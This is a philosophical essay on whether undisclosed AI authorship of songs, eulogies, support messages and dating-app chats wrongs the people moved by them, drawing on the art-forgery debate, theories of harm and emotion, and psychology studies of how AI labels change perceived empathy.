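# Does undisclosed AI origin wrong people who value an emotional experience?

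## Undisclosed AI origin, and the difference between harming and wronging

Something has undisclosed AI origin when an AI system produced all or the main part of it and the recipient neither knows this nor has been told. It may be a song, a letter, a painting or one side of a conversation. The recipient may be greatly moved and have exactly the experience they wanted, which makes it hard to say whether the concealment wrongs them. The question belongs partly to ethics and partly to the philosophy of art, where an older dispute over forged paintings raised many of the same issues.

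Four invented cases cover most of the ground.

A woman cries in her car while listening to a song about the death of a brother. The song is credited to a folk band with four named members and a short biography, but the band does not exist and an AI generated the song.

Suppose a man's mother dies, and her oldest friend gives a eulogy at the funeral without telling him that an AI wrote it. The eulogy helps him more than anything else that week.

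A student in distress writes to a support service and gets a reply that calms her. She assumes a volunteer wrote it, but an AI did, and no volunteer saw her message.

A man spends months talking to a woman he met on an app and grows attached to her. The woman does not exist, and a chatbot wrote every message.

Call these people the listener, the mourner, the help-seeker and the chat user.

### What varies between the cases

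Whoever invented the listener's band lied outright, and real projects have done the same. The Velvet Sundown, a folk-country act that appeared in June 2025, drew a million monthly listeners on Spotify. Its profile listed a "vocalist and mellotron sorcerer" called Gabe Farrow among other invented members, as The Fader reported in *The Velvet Sundown's AI saga is 2025's weirdest music story* (2025). The mourner's friend made no claim about authorship. She read aloud, and everyone in the room assumed the words were hers. The support service may not have claimed anything either, though signing the reply with a first name might count as a claim.

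Some ways of concealing AI use fall between lying and staying silent. In August 2026 the rapper Fenix Flexin admitted that AI had gone into his hit "RUBBERZ". *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With AI* (Catlin, 2026) reports that he had long insisted the song was a studio freestyle. He told a fan that he had never denied using AI and had said only that it played no part in the recording. Fans who took the freestyle story to rule out AI will feel that he denied it, though on a literal reading perhaps he did not. The amount of AI in the song was also disputed. The producer Medasin argued in a video that Flexin had layered his own voice over the output of an AI tool. Another rapper, Tyga, compared his own silence about AI to a magician's silence about his tricks, although a magician's audience knows there is a trick.

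The cases also differ in whether a human being stands behind the words. The mourner's friend knew his mother, chose to speak, and presumably meant what she read. *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* (Sahebi and Montefiore, 2026), the source of this case, treats it as a form of deception. The artist Olivia Tai collected similar admissions in a confession box for “AI secrets” in a San Francisco park. *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, lists some of them: a breakup text, an 80th-birthday letter to a girlfriend's grandmother, and “I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text.” The last is an odd intermediate case because the boyfriend's partner and their relationship are real, but the partner wrote none of the texts.

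The chat user is dealing only with a business, as happens in real cases. CNA's *'They did actually feel real'* (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic had uncovered a studio in China with more than 20 versions of a dating app for Americans. Three-quarters of the profiles were AI, and the studio hired real people mainly to appear on video calls. The help-seeker is in a similar position. An organisation set up the service, and the people in it may care about students in general, but none of them read what she wrote.

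Euronews (2025) reported that by early July 2025 the people behind The Velvet Sundown had rewritten its Spotify biography to call it “a synthetic music project guided by human creative direction”. A fan who read the news may have felt foolish, or angry, or nothing much. Feeling foolish or angry can be an ordinary harm. Someone who played the album once in June and never thought about the band again would have no such feelings. Lasting ignorance is the harder test, because it removes the distress of finding out and leaves only the concealment. Suppose that none of the four ever learns the truth.

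### Well-being, harm and wrong

Whether the concealment harmed any of them depends partly on what well-being is. Philosophers use the word for how well a life goes for the person living it, as opposed to how admirable or useful that life is. *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates what "for" means here with a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting.

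Theories of well-being divide into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. Desire theorists hold that a life goes better when the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship, are good for people in their own right. Hedonists are committed to the experience requirement, the claim that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects their experience. Some philosophers who reject hedonism also accept this requirement, because they think conscious states can be valuable for reasons other than their pleasantness.

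To harm someone is to make their life go worse for them than it otherwise would. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) states this idea exactly in the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event *e* is overall harmful for a person *S* if and only if *S* is better off in the closest possible world where *e* does not occur than *S* is as a result of *e*. That world is the one most like ours apart from the absence of *e*.

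Whether the help-seeker was harmed depends a good deal on which event we choose as *e*. If *e* is the sending of the AI's reply, we have to ask what would have happened without it. She might have waited until morning for a volunteer, in which case the reply did her good. Or a volunteer might have answered within minutes and calmed her just as well, in which case a hedonist would say the reply left her no better or worse off. If *e* is the concealment, the alternative is the same reply with a line stating that an AI wrote it. If that line would have spoiled the comfort, the concealment left her better off, at least in how she felt. Someone who thinks knowledge or human contact also makes a life go better will subtract something for their absence, and may or may not conclude that she was harmed on balance.

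The counterfactual definition has critics. The philosopher Adam Wingårdh, whose work LSE presented in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), calls such accounts dominant and thinks the usual objections, which rest on special cases, have limited force, but he raises a further problem. Edwards's *Harm Principles* sets out several rival definitions. Joseph Raz compares a person's position with the one they were in before, or with the one they are entitled to be in. If entitlement sets the baseline, and violating someone's rights makes them worse off, then every violation of a right is a harm. Other writers count only what damages a person's prospects in life, so a painful visit to the dentist usually does no harm. One advantage of the counterfactual definition for the four cases is that it leaves open whether a person can be wronged without being harmed.

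To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to that particular person, which philosophers call a directed duty. *In Defense of Directed Duties* (Jonker, 2017) gives the example of a promise to help Stephanie move house. If I break the promise, I do something wrong, and I also wrong Stephanie. According to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, a duty's direction matters most after a breach, because Stephanie is the proper person to receive an apology and redress, and she has the power to forgive.

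Other duties have no such addressee. *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* calls these "obligations period", in contrast to "bipolar" obligations. This distinction helps separate some complaints about AI from the question of whether the listener was wronged. One might object to the listener's band because it takes royalties from working musicians, or because it helps fill streaming catalogues with junk. Even if both objections were sound, they would not give the listener a grievance of her own.

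We can harm people without wronging them, as Bowen and Goodrich (2025) point out in *In defense of no one*. If a friend truthfully tells the listener that an AI made her favourite song, and the song never moves her again, the friend has probably harmed her a little but has not wronged her. There can also be a harmless wrong, in which one person breaches what they owe another but leaves the other's life no worse.

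### The unnoticed trespasser

*Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey 2017) discusses the standard example of a harmless wrong, which comes from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home without damaging the lock and naps in your bed. He brings his own lint-free pyjamas and a hairnet and leaves everything clean, and you never find out.

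Ripstein and most of the other philosophers who discuss the case think the stranger wrongs you. Ripstein takes the case to show that the law should protect people's sovereignty, roughly their authority over what is theirs, and not only prevent harm.

One reason to doubt that the napper wronged you is what the philosopher David Owens calls the injury hypothesis, the plausible idea that an act wrongs someone because it goes against some interest of theirs. Anyone who accepts both this and the experience requirement has to conclude that the napper did not wrong you, however unpleasant the story. A utilitarian who judges each act by its effect on total well-being reaches that conclusion more directly, because the napper feels rested and nobody feels worse.

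Such a sceptic still has to explain why the story bothers people, and can adapt an explanation from Edwards. Edwards accepts that the napper wrongs the owner, but tries to show that harm can still determine what the criminal law forbids. The owner might have come home early, and even a tiny risk is hard to justify when the possible harm is great and there is little reason to take the risk. A law that forbade only harmful trespass would also fail to stop people who wrongly believe a house is empty. The sceptic can then say that people are reacting to the kind of act, and that this instance of it wronged nobody.

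Some philosophers accept that an unnoticed trespass is wrong but deny that it is harmless. For Joel Feinberg, a trespass that the owner never notices can still set back an interest. Owens instead appeals to what he calls a normative interest: you have an interest in its being the case that people wrong you if they use your home without your consent. Healey finds this empty, like telling someone that singing a nursery rhyme wrongs a stranger on another continent because the stranger has an interest in their not singing it. That explanation doesn't show how the singing makes the stranger's life go any worse.

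Healey's alternative draws on the contractualism of T. M. Scanlon, for whom an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. People's interests help determine which principles they could reasonably reject. You could reasonably reject a rule that let strangers use your bed, because of your interests in privacy and autonomy. So you may legitimately expect strangers not to use it, and one who does wrongs you, whether or not he sets back any of your interests on that occasion.

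This version carries over to undisclosed AI origin more easily than the others. The question would be whether recipients, given the interests they generally have, could reasonably reject a rule that let people pass off an AI's work as a person's. If they could, whoever invented the band may have wronged this listener even though she lost nothing. But the analogy has a weak point, because the bed is clearly yours, while it is far from obvious what the listener had a claim to beyond the song she chose to play. The trespasser case shows at most that harmless wrongs exist, so we would still need a separate argument that concealing an AI's authorship is one of them.

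Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, tries to give such an argument for a related case. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person's likeness. In an example Kirkpatrick takes from Carl Öhman, someone makes a pornographic deepfake for private use, with technology that guarantees that neither its subject nor anyone else will ever learn of it. Kirkpatrick argues that the maker still wrongs the subject by usurping their authority over their own image and identity. The argument does not transfer directly, because the victim is the person depicted, whereas the listener and the mourner are in the position of an audience. Kirkpatrick also concedes that some readers will not share the intuition, calls the result a stalemate, and offers the account to those who do share it. Intuitions about the four cases are unlikely to be firmer than intuitions about the deepfake.

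### Three ways to value an emotional experience

People who say they value an emotional experience can mean quite different things. A useful way to distinguish these meanings is to ask what could replace the source of the experience without loss.

Some people value the feeling itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who listens to Alison Krauss because they enjoy it and needs no further reason. Any song that gave this listener the same feeling would do as well, whoever or whatever made it.

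Valuing a feeling as a response to another mind is more demanding. The woman in the car may have cried because she thought somebody had lost a brother and found words for it. Any songwriter who had done so would be enough, including a stranger who died two centuries ago. An AI with no such loss behind it would not be. But it can be unclear how much human work went into a song, as The Velvet Sundown's reference to “human creative direction” suggests.

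A feeling can also matter as a sign of a relationship. The mourner wanted to hear from his mother's friend. A sincere eulogy from a stranger would not have satisfied him, and neither would one the friend had bought from a human ghostwriter, so his complaint, if he has one, may not be about AI in particular. Scott Claessens, a researcher at the University of Bristol, told the Associated Press that people want effort in their social relationships because it signals investment in the relationship. That would explain why the friend's own clumsy paragraph might have meant more to the mourner than a polished one.

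Most people probably want some mix of these. The chat user wants pleasant evenings, a mind on the other side, and that woman in particular. The help-seeker may want only to calm down, or she may want someone to have heard her, and the service cannot tell which from her message.

Whether undisclosed AI origin wrongs people may depend on what they value in the experience. Someone who values only the feeling got all of it, so any wrong to them would have to be something other than the loss of a good. Someone who values responding to another mind had the feeling without the other mind. For the mourner, it depends on what the eulogy was a sign of, because the friend may have loved his mother dearly and still not have written a word of it. A band with a million listeners is addressing all these kinds of people.

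Philosophers have three main accounts of what is bad about the concealment. Hedonists consider only its effect on experience, so they have no objection if the experience is good and the secret is kept. On the deception account, the fault is that someone knowingly causes or sustains a false belief about where the song or message came from. Defenders of the relational account hold that people owe it to one another to say and do certain things personally, such as offering condolences, and that secretly handing these to an AI breaks that duty.

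## Forgery in art: whether origin matters when nobody can tell

Philosophers of art were arguing about concealed origins long before AI, and the example they return to most often is *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, a fake Vermeer by the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren. In 1937, soon after van Meegeren painted it, Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, announced it as a lost Vermeer. Bredius was plainly moved by it, calling it "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft" and finding in it a sentiment and a grasp of the Bible story that no other Vermeer could match.

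As Dutton tells the story in *Artistic Crimes*, van Meegeren wanted revenge on the critics who had refused to take his own paintings seriously. He planned to forge a Vermeer, wait for the praise and then confess, so that the critics would have to admit either that they could not judge paintings or that he was as good as Vermeer. He used only badger-hair brushes, so that no modern bristle would be left in the paint, ground his own lapis lazuli, collected old canvases and found a way to make new paint crack like old paint. According to Keazor's *Mieux que l'original* (2013), he said that the picture came from an old Italian collection. This suited Bredius, because scholars had long hoped to find work from a supposed Italian period of Vermeer's.

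The first forgery earned van Meegeren so much money that he kept quiet and made more, over a dozen in total, under the names of Vermeer, Terborch and de Hooch. He might never have confessed if one had not ended up in Hermann Göring's collection. After the war the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and his defense was that he had painted it himself. Some critics did not believe him, a few of them for years. Later tests on the lead and radium in the pigment proved him right.

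The colours and faces that people had admired in *Emmaus* at the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam were all still there after Han van Meegeren confessed to forging it, so it is surprisingly hard to say what the painting had lost.

### The argument that it lost nothing

Arthur Koestler, the novelist and essayist, and the philosopher Alfred Lessing both argued in 1965 that a painting can be a forgery without being any less beautiful. Their shared argument has four steps:

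1. A painting's aesthetic value depends only on how it looks.
2. *Emmaus* looked the same after the confession as before.
3. So its aesthetic value was the same after the confession as before.
4. So anyone who thought it less beautiful afterwards was responding to something else, such as the name on the label.

Philosophers call step 1 formalism. It was close to orthodoxy in the early twentieth century, and most of the replies attack it.

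Koestler thought the "something else" was often snobbery. He criticized buyers who pay an enormous sum for a Picasso drawing but have no interest in a reproduction they could not tell from it. Lothar Malskat painted saints in Lübeck and passed them off as medieval frescoes. The Art and Culture Zone (2017), a blog, quotes Koestler asking whether the saints were any less beautiful because Malskat had painted them.

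Lessing had more sympathy for the disappointed admirer. He agreed that the beauty was intact, but he thought a forgery was at fault for lacking originality. Originality in his sense belongs to the whole output of an artist or school, and we judge it against the period, so not every picture has to be unlike every other. Van Meegeren added nothing to the art of the twentieth century by repeating a way of painting that was new when Vermeer used it in the seventeenth.

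Lessing's position is easier to state using a later distinction, drawn by Tomas Kulka and others, between aesthetic and artistic value. Aesthetic value is what we can assess by looking, while artistic value includes what the artist achieved and where the work stands in the history of art. Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* pleased hardly anybody at first, as Hyde (2024) notes in *Forging Artistic Value*, but almost every anthology of twentieth-century painting now includes it. On Lessing's view, *Emmaus* is the reverse, with plenty of aesthetic value but very little artistic achievement.

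Unoriginality, though, is probably not what bothers people about forgeries. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, imagines that Braque had passed off his Cubist paintings as Picassos to get a better price. Those would be forgeries, even though their style would suit their date perfectly. Conversely, the artists Komar and Melamid openly work in past styles to comment on art history, and nobody calls them forgers. Dutton adds the example of a musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece he composed in advance. The music is his own, but he has still misled the audience.

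These examples suggest that the trouble with a forgery is what the forger leads people to believe, while Lessing looked for it in the painting itself. Irvin supports this with a definition from the philosopher Michael Wreen, on which a forged Vermeer is a painting that isn't a genuine Vermeer but that someone presents as one, intending to deceive. Wreen notes that this covers artists who never lived. A forger can invent a painter named Jones and sell you a painting as a genuine Jones, much as someone can invent a folk band.

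### Learning to see the difference

Nelson Goodman, in *Languages of Art* (1968), questioned the phrase "how it looks" in step 1. Suppose a laboratory has told you which of two pictures is the original and which is the copy, but you cannot see any difference. Goodman thought there was already an aesthetic difference between them for you, because of what you know. Allesøe (2018), in *Goodman and Cavell on fakes*, quotes his three reasons. The knowledge is evidence that there may be a difference you could learn to see. It makes your present looking training for seeing that difference. And it changes your experience now, because you will search the two pictures differently.

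Goodman argued that looking is a skill that depends on the examples we have practised on. This was his explanation for how van Meegeren fooled the experts of the 1930s, when any informed amateur can now pick out his work. Bredius had one unfamiliar picture to compare with the known Vermeers. Once he accepted it, it counted as a Vermeer too, so the next forgery only had to resemble a group that already contained one. Each accepted forgery made the group look more like van Meegeren's work. Dutton accepts this explanation, and wonders how anybody could have been fooled by some of the later forgeries. After van Meegeren confessed, scholars could group his paintings separately from the Vermeers, and the difference became easy to see.

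Allesøe repeats an objection from another critic, Steele, who asked why anyone should call this difference aesthetic. Sorting paintings correctly by author seems like archival work. Goodman also denied that he was showing forgeries to be worse, and his argument allows that the copy might be the better picture.

Even if Goodman is right, the difference he describes exists only for someone who knows the painting is a forgery, and the people who saw it in Rotterdam before the war did not know. He could say only that they missed a reason to look harder. That matters to a student of Vermeer, but perhaps not at all to a casual visitor.

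### What the artist did

Dutton answers Koestler with a story in which Smith hears a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes* and marvels at the pianist's speed and control. His friend Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the recording. Smith loses his enthusiasm. By Koestler's reasoning Smith is a snob, or at least confused, since he could not hear the difference. But most people will think his reaction makes sense, since he had admired the pianist for a feat that the pianist had not performed.

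Dutton thinks all art is like this, including the arts in which we never see the artist at work. If an object we had admired as a carving turns out to be an accident of nature, we can still call it jagged or even graceful, but we can't call it witty or economical, because those words credit someone with having done something. When we listen to Schubert's "Erlkönig", we partly hear how he coped with the different voices in Goethe's poem. Italian painters of the fifteenth century had to give the Madonna a red robe and a blue cloak, colours that are hard to harmonise, and we miss a good deal in Ghirlandaio or Filippino Lippi unless we know they had no choice.

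Dutton's footnotes include a remark by the philosopher Kendall Walton that a theist may see the hand of God in the Grand Canyon, but that making it was hardly an achievement for a God that powerful. One could say something similar about a song that an AI produced in seconds.

On Dutton's account, a forger misrepresents an achievement as well as attaching the wrong name. Someone who admires *Emmaus* as a seventeenth-century painter's answer to seventeenth-century problems is admiring something that never happened. Dutton accepts the implication that some false attributions hardly matter. We would not have to rethink some stanzas of decent Keats much if Shelley turned out to have written them. Dutton also allows that custom affects what counts as the achievement. If record companies began to credit engineers for their changes of tempo, listeners could admire the engineering, and nobody would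 make Smith's mistake.

Irvin objects that a greater achievement does not always make a better work. She imagines a painter who is losing her sight and works through a small magnifying glass, so she has to remember the fine detail of the rest of the canvas while she paints each part. Two passages in her best picture do not match, which has long puzzled critics. Learning about her eyes will explain the mismatch to them and may make them admire her more, but it is still a flaw. Dutton could reply that such private difficulties don't count. But his own examples include a painter who has to fit a duke's hunting dogs into a family portrait, and it is hard to see why the dogs should count if the failing sight does not. Irvin seems right about the flaw. Still, Dutton does not need every fact about the making of a work to matter, and in Smith's case it is enough that he was listening for the pianist's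 finger work.

Hyde thinks that forgeries can have artistic value as well as aesthetic value, though the usual view is that they have only the latter. A perfect copy takes great skill, and since we prize faithful reproduction in a pianist, we have some reason to prize it in a copyist. Rembrandt's copy of a painting by Pieter Lastman may even be worth more as art than the original, because Rembrandt made it. A forgery can also become famous as a fake and have a history of its own. After van Meegeren was exposed as a forger, the paintings he had signed with his own name rose in price, and other people, most notably his son Jacques, began to forge them.

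Hyde also appeals to Bredius, and argues that if experts found so much meaning in *Emmaus*, it must have had some. This is less convincing, because Bredius thought he was looking into the mind of Vermeer, and praise based on that mistake is poor evidence of how the picture would have been received without it. A forgery also can't be famous as a fake while the secret lasts. But Hyde and Dutton disagree less than they seem to, since Dutton calls van Meegeren's achievement "far from negligible". The visitors in Rotterdam were looking at a real achievement, though it was van Meegeren's rather than Vermeer's.

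### Where a work comes from and what it is like

Walton had attacked formalism more directly in "Categories of Art" (1970). He imagines a society that has no painting but has an art form called guernicas. Every guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but in relief, so that some have rolling surfaces and others jagged ones. People there would see Picasso's painting as a perfectly flat guernica. Walton guesses that they would find it cold and lifeless, or perhaps restful, where we find it violent (passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression*, 2020).

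Both societies look at the same surface but see it in different categories, so they take different features for granted. Walton held that some categories are correct for any given work, and that the work's history helps to decide which. If he is right, two things can look exactly alike and differ aesthetically, so step 3 of the formalist argument does not follow from step 2.

Forgery does not fit this neatly. In *Aesthetic Properties*, fifty years after his original paper, Walton says that we do not normally see a picture as forged or unforged. Where forgery makes an aesthetic difference, it does so by changing which categories are correct. This might be true of *Emmaus*, whose figures have deep-set, hollow eyes that Irvin compares to photographs of 1930s celebrities. Those eyes would be strange and arresting in a painting from 1660 but are a period fashion in one from 1937. But Walton's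 original paper also counted the artist's intention among the things that make a category correct, and van Meegeren intended people to see his picture as a Vermeer. So it isn't obvious that his confession changed the right way of seeing it.

Levinson (1998), in *The ontology of music*, goes further and makes origin part of what a musical work is. On his account, a work is a structure of sounds as a particular composer picked it out in a particular musical and historical setting. According to the aesthetician Tanabe, Levinson reasons that a work has to be specific enough to have the qualities we care about, and some of those qualities depend on the setting in which someone composed it. In Levinson's example, if Richard Strauss had written the notes of *Pierrot lunaire* in 1897, fifteen years before Schoenberg did, his piece would have been more bizarre and more upsetting than Schoenberg's.

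In the early 1990s, a manuscript of six unknown piano sonatas attributed to Haydn surfaced, and H. C. Robbins Landon, a leading Haydn scholar, declared them genuine. Negrich (2011), in *Philosophy of Art Forgeries*, reports that a retraction appeared a month later. Suspicion fell on Winfried Michel, a flute player who had supplied the only copy. If Michel wrote them and Levinson is right, Landon's mistake went beyond naming the wrong composer, because the works he praised never existed and the sonatas Michel wrote were different works with the same notes.

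One objection to Levinson is that the setting in which people hear a piece also shapes the qualities they find in it, so it is unclear why only the composer's setting should determine what the work is. Even if Levinson is right, someone who just wanted to hear some pleasant sonatas that afternoon still heard some.

### Being near the real thing

Carolyn Korsmeyer's account is closer than the others to the case of the woman who cries in her car, because it starts from a feeling. In 2009 people queued to see Abraham Lincoln's draft of the Gettysburg Address at the Library of Congress. When the library displayed a facsimile that nobody could tell from the original by eye, no queue formed. Windsor's *There is no aesthetic experience of the genuine* discusses Korsmeyer's view that genuine things can give us a thrill, or "a small dose of awe", that copies cannot, and that genuineness is itself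 an aesthetic property. She traces the thrill to touch. Lincoln touched that paper, so being near it makes us feel linked to him. In another of her examples, from Jane Austen's *Emma*, Harriet Smith secretly keeps a stub of pencil because Mr Elton once used it.

Matthes, in *Authenticity and the Aesthetic Experience of History*, doubts that touch explains much. Lincoln's socks touched Lincoln too, but it is hard to imagine them drawing the same crowds. Leonardo's lesser-known drawings are as genuine as the *Mona Lisa*, yet people walk past them. Matthes thinks much of the appeal comes from what people know about an object's place in history, and that an object need not be original to have this appeal. A science museum in Vermont plays modern reconstructions of the birdsong of earlier periods, and a visitor who closes her eyes can feel that she is in another century. Matthes also describes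 a New Orleans clock dealer who likes some patina on a clock and adds new patina when he has had to clean off the old.

The museum's birdsong is a good example of how an open reconstruction can move people, since presumably nobody thinks it was recorded in Vermont in 1875. It doesn't settle what we should think of a reconstruction that someone passes off as original. The clock is closer to that case, at least if the dealer doesn't tell his customers.

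Windsor makes a different objection, that everything is genuine under some description. The facsimile of the Address, for example, is a genuine facsimile. When the original moves people, it does so because Lincoln wrote it, and they do not appreciate its genuineness as something extra.

Korsmeyer's argument has a further difficulty when nobody discovers the fake. She thinks the belief that a thing is genuine gives the experience its special character. If the library had displayed the facsimile as the original, people would still have queued and felt a little awe. Korsmeyer could say that they missed a real connection to Lincoln, but not that they missed the feeling.

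### What a forgery does to the people who trust it

Irvin thinks these debates concentrate too much on the forged object. She says nobody judges art from scratch. We learn what to look for by trusting critics, and artists whose earlier work has impressed us, and we stop trusting them if it doesn't help. If a landscape puzzles us, the fact that Cézanne painted it is a good reason to keep looking. Irvin thinks we could not learn without this kind of trust, though Koestler might call it snobbery.

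A forger exploits this way of learning. While people took *Emmaus* for a Vermeer, they saw its hollow eyes as a trait of his work. The look was fashionable in the 1930s, which probably helped critics love the picture, and Vermeer's name then made the fashion seem to go back to him. Van Meegeren also forged Hals and de Hooch, so these painters would have seemed to share traits with Vermeer that were really van Meegeren's. Someone who had never seen *Emmaus* could pick up mistaken ideas about Dutch painting from people who had.

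Removing the picture from display does not correct these ideas. Irvin wants people to keep studying forgeries after they are exposed, because comparing them with the originals shows where everyone went wrong. The problem may be widespread. Negrich reports that Thomas Hoving, who worked as a curator at the Metropolitan Museum, claimed that about 40 per cent of the works he had examined were forged, misattributed or so heavily restored that little of the original remained.

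Irvin acknowledges that the damage varies a great deal. A forgery in a collector's house misleads only the few people who see it. A forger who imitates a style perfectly may do little harm, since viewers learn nothing false about the style, although they will still be wrong about who could paint like that and when. Innocent errors can do the same damage. Hyde imagines that the discoverers of a Roman statue, the Augustus of Prima Porta, had mistaken it for the work of the Greek sculptor Polykleitos. Everyone who believed them would have learned something false without any forgery.

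### Whose complaint it is

Irvin and Negrich both say they are setting aside the moral problem with forgery. Most of this literature is about works of art, and it does not directly show whether van Meegeren wronged anybody.

In 1496 Michelangelo carved a sleeping cupid, and either he or a friend buried it for a while to make it look ancient. Cardinal Raffaele Riario bought it for 200 crowns, found out it was new and wanted his money back. According to Negrich, art lovers laughed at him and scolded him for failing to see how good the statue was. But Riario could have agreed that it was a fine statue and still had a complaint, because he had paid for an antique and somebody had lied to him.

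People who feel cheated by a forgery may be complaining that the work is worse than they thought, that it has damaged their understanding of art, or that someone lied to them. Only the last two complaints bear directly on whether anyone has wronged them. A painter who signs his own name to a bad painting, or to one that took less work than we suppose, does not wrong the people who look at it. Even if Dutton is right that *Emmaus* was a lesser achievement than a real Vermeer, that alone gives visitors no grievance. They have a grievance because van Meegeren misled them about it.

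Damage to understanding does happen to a person. A woman who has spent years learning to see Vermeer, and whose idea of him now includes van Meegeren's faces, has lost something that she would mind losing. Whether anyone wronged her depends on whether they owed her better. If she had picked up the error from scholars who made an honest mistake, we would ask at most whether they had been careless. But van Meegeren misled her knowingly, abusing the kind of trust that Irvin thinks every learner needs, so she has a fairly strong complaint against him. A visitor who looked at the picture once, liked it and never thought about Dutch painting again has a much weaker one.

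That visitor can still complain that someone lied to her, whoever is right about beauty. If Koestler is right, *Emmaus* is as beautiful as anyone ever thought, but Van Meegeren still passed it off as a seventeenth-century painting from an Italian collection and made a great deal of money. Perhaps he owed the truth even to Göring, who deserves little sympathy.

But someone who buys a used car with a wound-back odometer can make the same complaint, which has nothing to do with art or with being moved. If the lie matters more to the visitor than to the car buyer, it is probably because of what her feeling was about. Bredius wrongly thought he had found Vermeer's own understanding of the story. Somebody else may have wept in front of the picture because two men at supper recognise a friend they had thought was dead, and van Meegeren had not lied about that.

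## What people's feelings are about, and what an AI label changes

Bredius and the visitor who wept over the two men at supper saw the same painting, but different things moved them, so only Bredius's feeling depended on a mistake. Philosophers distinguish an emotion's object, which is what the emotion is about, from its cause. Too much coffee may cause your annoyance with your brother, but the object of the annoyance is still your brother.

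When we feel an emotion, we usually take its object to have some feature. When we fear a dog, we take it to be dangerous, and when we are grateful to someone, we take them to have meant us well. An emotion is fitting when its object really has that feature. In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against confusing whether a feeling is fitting with whether it is morally proper. If a cruel joke is funny, amusement fits it, even if a decent person would try not to laugh. They also noted that an emotion can have the wrong shape, as when we fear a harmless dog, or the wrong size, as when we are terrified of a slightly dangerous one.

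One experience can contain several emotions, some fitting and some not. Suppose the help-seeker was relieved to read in the AI's reply that panic attacks pass. Her relief is fitting, because they do pass. If she was also grateful to the volunteer she imagined staying up to read her message, that gratitude isn't fitting, because nobody did. The listener's pleasure in the melody is fitting, whoever or whatever produced it. Some of the mourner's gratitude is fitting, because his mother's friend did come to the funeral and speak, but he owes less than he would to someone who had struggled to find those words. The chat user's love isn't fitting, because the woman he loves doesn't exist.

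An unfitting emotion is a kind of error, but it may be nobody's fault. For example, nobody has wronged a hiker who panics at a harmless snake. Fit still matters to the four cases because concealment can affect whether an emotion fits without changing how it feels.

### Weeping for Anna Karenina

Learning the truth does not neatly remove people's unfitting feelings and leave the fitting ones. In "How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?" (1975), Colin Radford asks you to imagine having a drink with a man who tells you a harrowing story about his sister. You are harrowed, and then he says that he has no sister and made it all up. Radford thinks you can't go on being harrowed, though you may well be embarrassed. So pity seems to need a belief that somebody is suffering. Yet people weep for Anna Karenina while knowing that Tolstoy invented her.

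The puzzle is that three plausible claims cannot all be true:

1. Readers pity Anna.
2. We can pity someone only if we believe that they exist and suffer.
3. Readers do not believe that Anna exists.

Radford concluded that readers are inconsistent, though in a natural and familiar way. Kendall Walton denied the first claim, arguing that readers play a game of make-believe in which they feel something like pity without literally pitying anyone. Other philosophers, including Noël Carroll, rejected the second claim and held that a vivid thought is enough to cause an emotion. Someone standing safely on a cliff can shudder at the thought of falling without believing they are about to fall.

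All these philosophers accept that people can at least still cry when they know that nobody suffered. So an emotion does not always depend on a false belief, and the listener might have cried at the song about the dead brother even if she had known that an AI generated it. Songwriters often invent such deaths, and audiences know this.

But the man with the invented sister is harder to dismiss. Like Tolstoy, he made up a woman, but Tolstoy's readers knew she was fictional. A folk song can fit either case. If the listener heard the brother as a character, he is like Anna. If the band's biography led her to think that the singer had buried him, she is closer to the person who believed the story about the sister. The help-seeker can't treat the reply as fiction, because it was about her own bad night.

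Readers of Tolstoy may also have a feeling about Tolstoy himself, that he understood despair and that they are not alone in having felt it. That feeling is not make-believe, and it depends on someone having understood.

### The same words under two labels

Psychologists have tested how hearing that an AI was involved affects people's feelings. Most of their experiments measure the label effect, which is the change in people's response to the same content when they hear that an AI made it.

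Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the real source of a message from the source that the recipient believed in. Participants described a difficult situation in their own lives. Some got a reply from another participant and some from Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot. The researchers then told them either that a person had written the reply or that Bing Chat had, regardless of which was true. In all, 456 people rated the replies they got. A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reran the analysis on the researchers' data and got these differences between average ratings on seven-point scales:

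| What participants rated | Gain when the label said "human" | Gain when an AI had really written it |
|---|---|---|
| How accurately the reply captured what they had said | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| How far they felt heard | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| How well the responder understood them | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| How connected they felt to the responder | 0.93 | 0.64 |

For feeling heard, the label effect was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49), which psychologists would call medium-sized. It did not interact with the effect of who wrote the reply, so the AI's replies did better under either label. On average, people therefore felt most heard when an AI had written the reply but they believed it came from a person, as the help-seeker does. Honestly labelled AI and human replies made people feel about equally heard. Wakslak said in a USC press release (2024) that the two effects essentially cancelled each other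 out.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, used only AI replies and varied only whether they were labelled as human or AI. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people who thought a human had answered them found the reply more empathic and supportive. They also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a student project at Stanford, describes the design of the first study. Participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while, they believed, either an AI or another participant wrote back. The label's effect on perceived empathy was d = 0.34. Zhao repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model and found a somewhat larger effect, d = 0.47.

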